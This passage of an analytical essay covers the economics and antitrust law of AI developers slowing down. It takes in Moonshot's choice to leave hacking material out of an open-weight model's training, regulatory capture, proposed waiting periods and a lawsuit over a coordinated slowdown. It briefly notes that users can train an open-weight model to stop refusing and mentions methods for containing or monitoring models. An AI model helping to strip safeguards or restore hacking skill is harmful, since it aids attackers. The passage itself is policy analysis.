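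Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November, so anyone can download the model and modify it. This makes the choice of safeguard important. Users can often train a model to stop refusing requests. If the developer leaves the material out of the training data, users have to teach the model something it never learned. That takes more work, though a determined group with its own data could still do it.

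The commercial cost appears to have been small. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis. If hacking skill made up 5% of such an index, a 9.5-point cut in that skill's score would lower the overall score by about half a point. Most buyers want a model for programming or office work and would not notice the difference.

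But Moonshot may still have lost sales despite its high rank. Companies that test their own defences need a model that can find weaknesses, so they have a reason to prefer the version that scored 90.5%. The rank also doesn't show that any customer chose Kimi because of the cut. The case suggests only that a developer can give up some performance in a dangerous speciality and stay ahead of its closest competitors when most buyers are comparing models on something else.

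Competitors can undo this benefit. Attackers will use the best hacking model they can get. If another developer publishes one that scores 90%, Moonshot's restraint will no longer protect anyone, but Moonshot will still bear the disadvantages. Under a clause like OpenAI's, Moonshot could then argue for putting the material back.

### Whether rules that slow everyone help the leaders

A developer that rivals could overtake if it slowed down alone may ask the government to slow everyone down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics accused the signatories of naivety about China and of asking Washington to stop work that they could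 stop themselves. Critics also accused them of regulatory capture, which means using government rules to serve the companies being regulated.

The economic theory behind this accusation comes from Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who explained in 1983 how a company can profit by raising its rivals' costs. A rule that raises everybody's costs can still make one company richer if it raises the market price by more than it raises that company's cost per customer. They cite a case from coal mining, in which large mechanised mines could benefit from higher wages across the industry because smaller mines used more labour per tonne.

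Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $30 million a year on safety tests. This costs $1 per customer for a developer with 30 million paying customers and $30 per customer for one with a million. If the small developer raises its price by $3 to recover part of the expense, and the large one can do the same without losing customers, the large one collects an extra $90 million. After paying for the tests, it would be $60 million better off because of the law, even if the tests were useless.

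If a rule makes every developer wait three months, a company that was two months ahead is still two months ahead. It loses some sales by launching later but doesn't lose customers to a competitor that kept going. The leading company therefore has more reason to support a delay for everyone than to delay alone, whether it cares about safety or only about its position.

Amodei had already answered the charge of regulatory capture in October 2025, when David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made it against Anthropic. Amodei said that the Californian safety law Anthropic supported exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic depends on start-ups as customers. The exemption deals well with the example above, because the small developer would not have to pay for the tests. But a developer just above the limit would have to pay, and it would have to spread its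 costs over far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Sacks repeated the charge in response to Amodei's November essay, in which Amodei proposed rules for frontier developers that include risk assessments, outside tests and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a wait would probably set back the leading companies most, since they are the first to have a model worth using for this. But it could also stop a company in third place from catching up through a sudden burst of automated research.

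Lobbying alone doesn't show whether a company is sincere, because a company trapped in a collective action problem wants rules that bind its competitors, and so does a company that wants to burden them. The details of a proposal are more informative. A developer is harder to accuse of raising its rivals' costs if it supports exemptions for small competitors, accepts rules that fall mainly on itself and slows down before the law requires it. Anthropic's delay counts in its favour, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that might gain much more from favourable regulation.

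### The lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown

Companies could also agree to slow down, but antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI business supported the call. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that these public statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

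A subscriber who pays $20 a month loses $15 of value if a model worth $5 a month more to them arrives three months late. A coordinated delay therefore harms that subscriber much as a coordinated price rise would. Askell and colleagues compare a race to cut safety with a price war, which is also a collective action problem for companies. Governments forbid companies to end a price war by agreement because customers benefit from it. A race to cut safety is different when it harms people outside the market, but a subscriber who wants the newest model may still lose from ending it.

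Proving an illegal agreement takes more than showing that several executives said similar things. American companies can generally act alike if each decides independently, and the law usually protects them when they jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would hurt competitors. But good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition was dangerous.

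Anthropic's pretraining delay is therefore fairly safe legally if the company decided on it alone. A promise by Anthropic to wait as long as OpenAI waits would carry more legal risk, although Askell and colleagues' analysis recommends this sort of assurance. In the payoff example, a developer needed to be at least two thirds sure that its competitor would be careful. Asking the competitor is the most direct way to become sure, but a company's lawyers may advise against it.

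Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Askell and colleagues had suggested starting with joint safety research, provided it doesn't reduce competition. Companies can share methods for containing or monitoring models without agreeing on when to release them, and these methods make it easier for all of them to be cautious.
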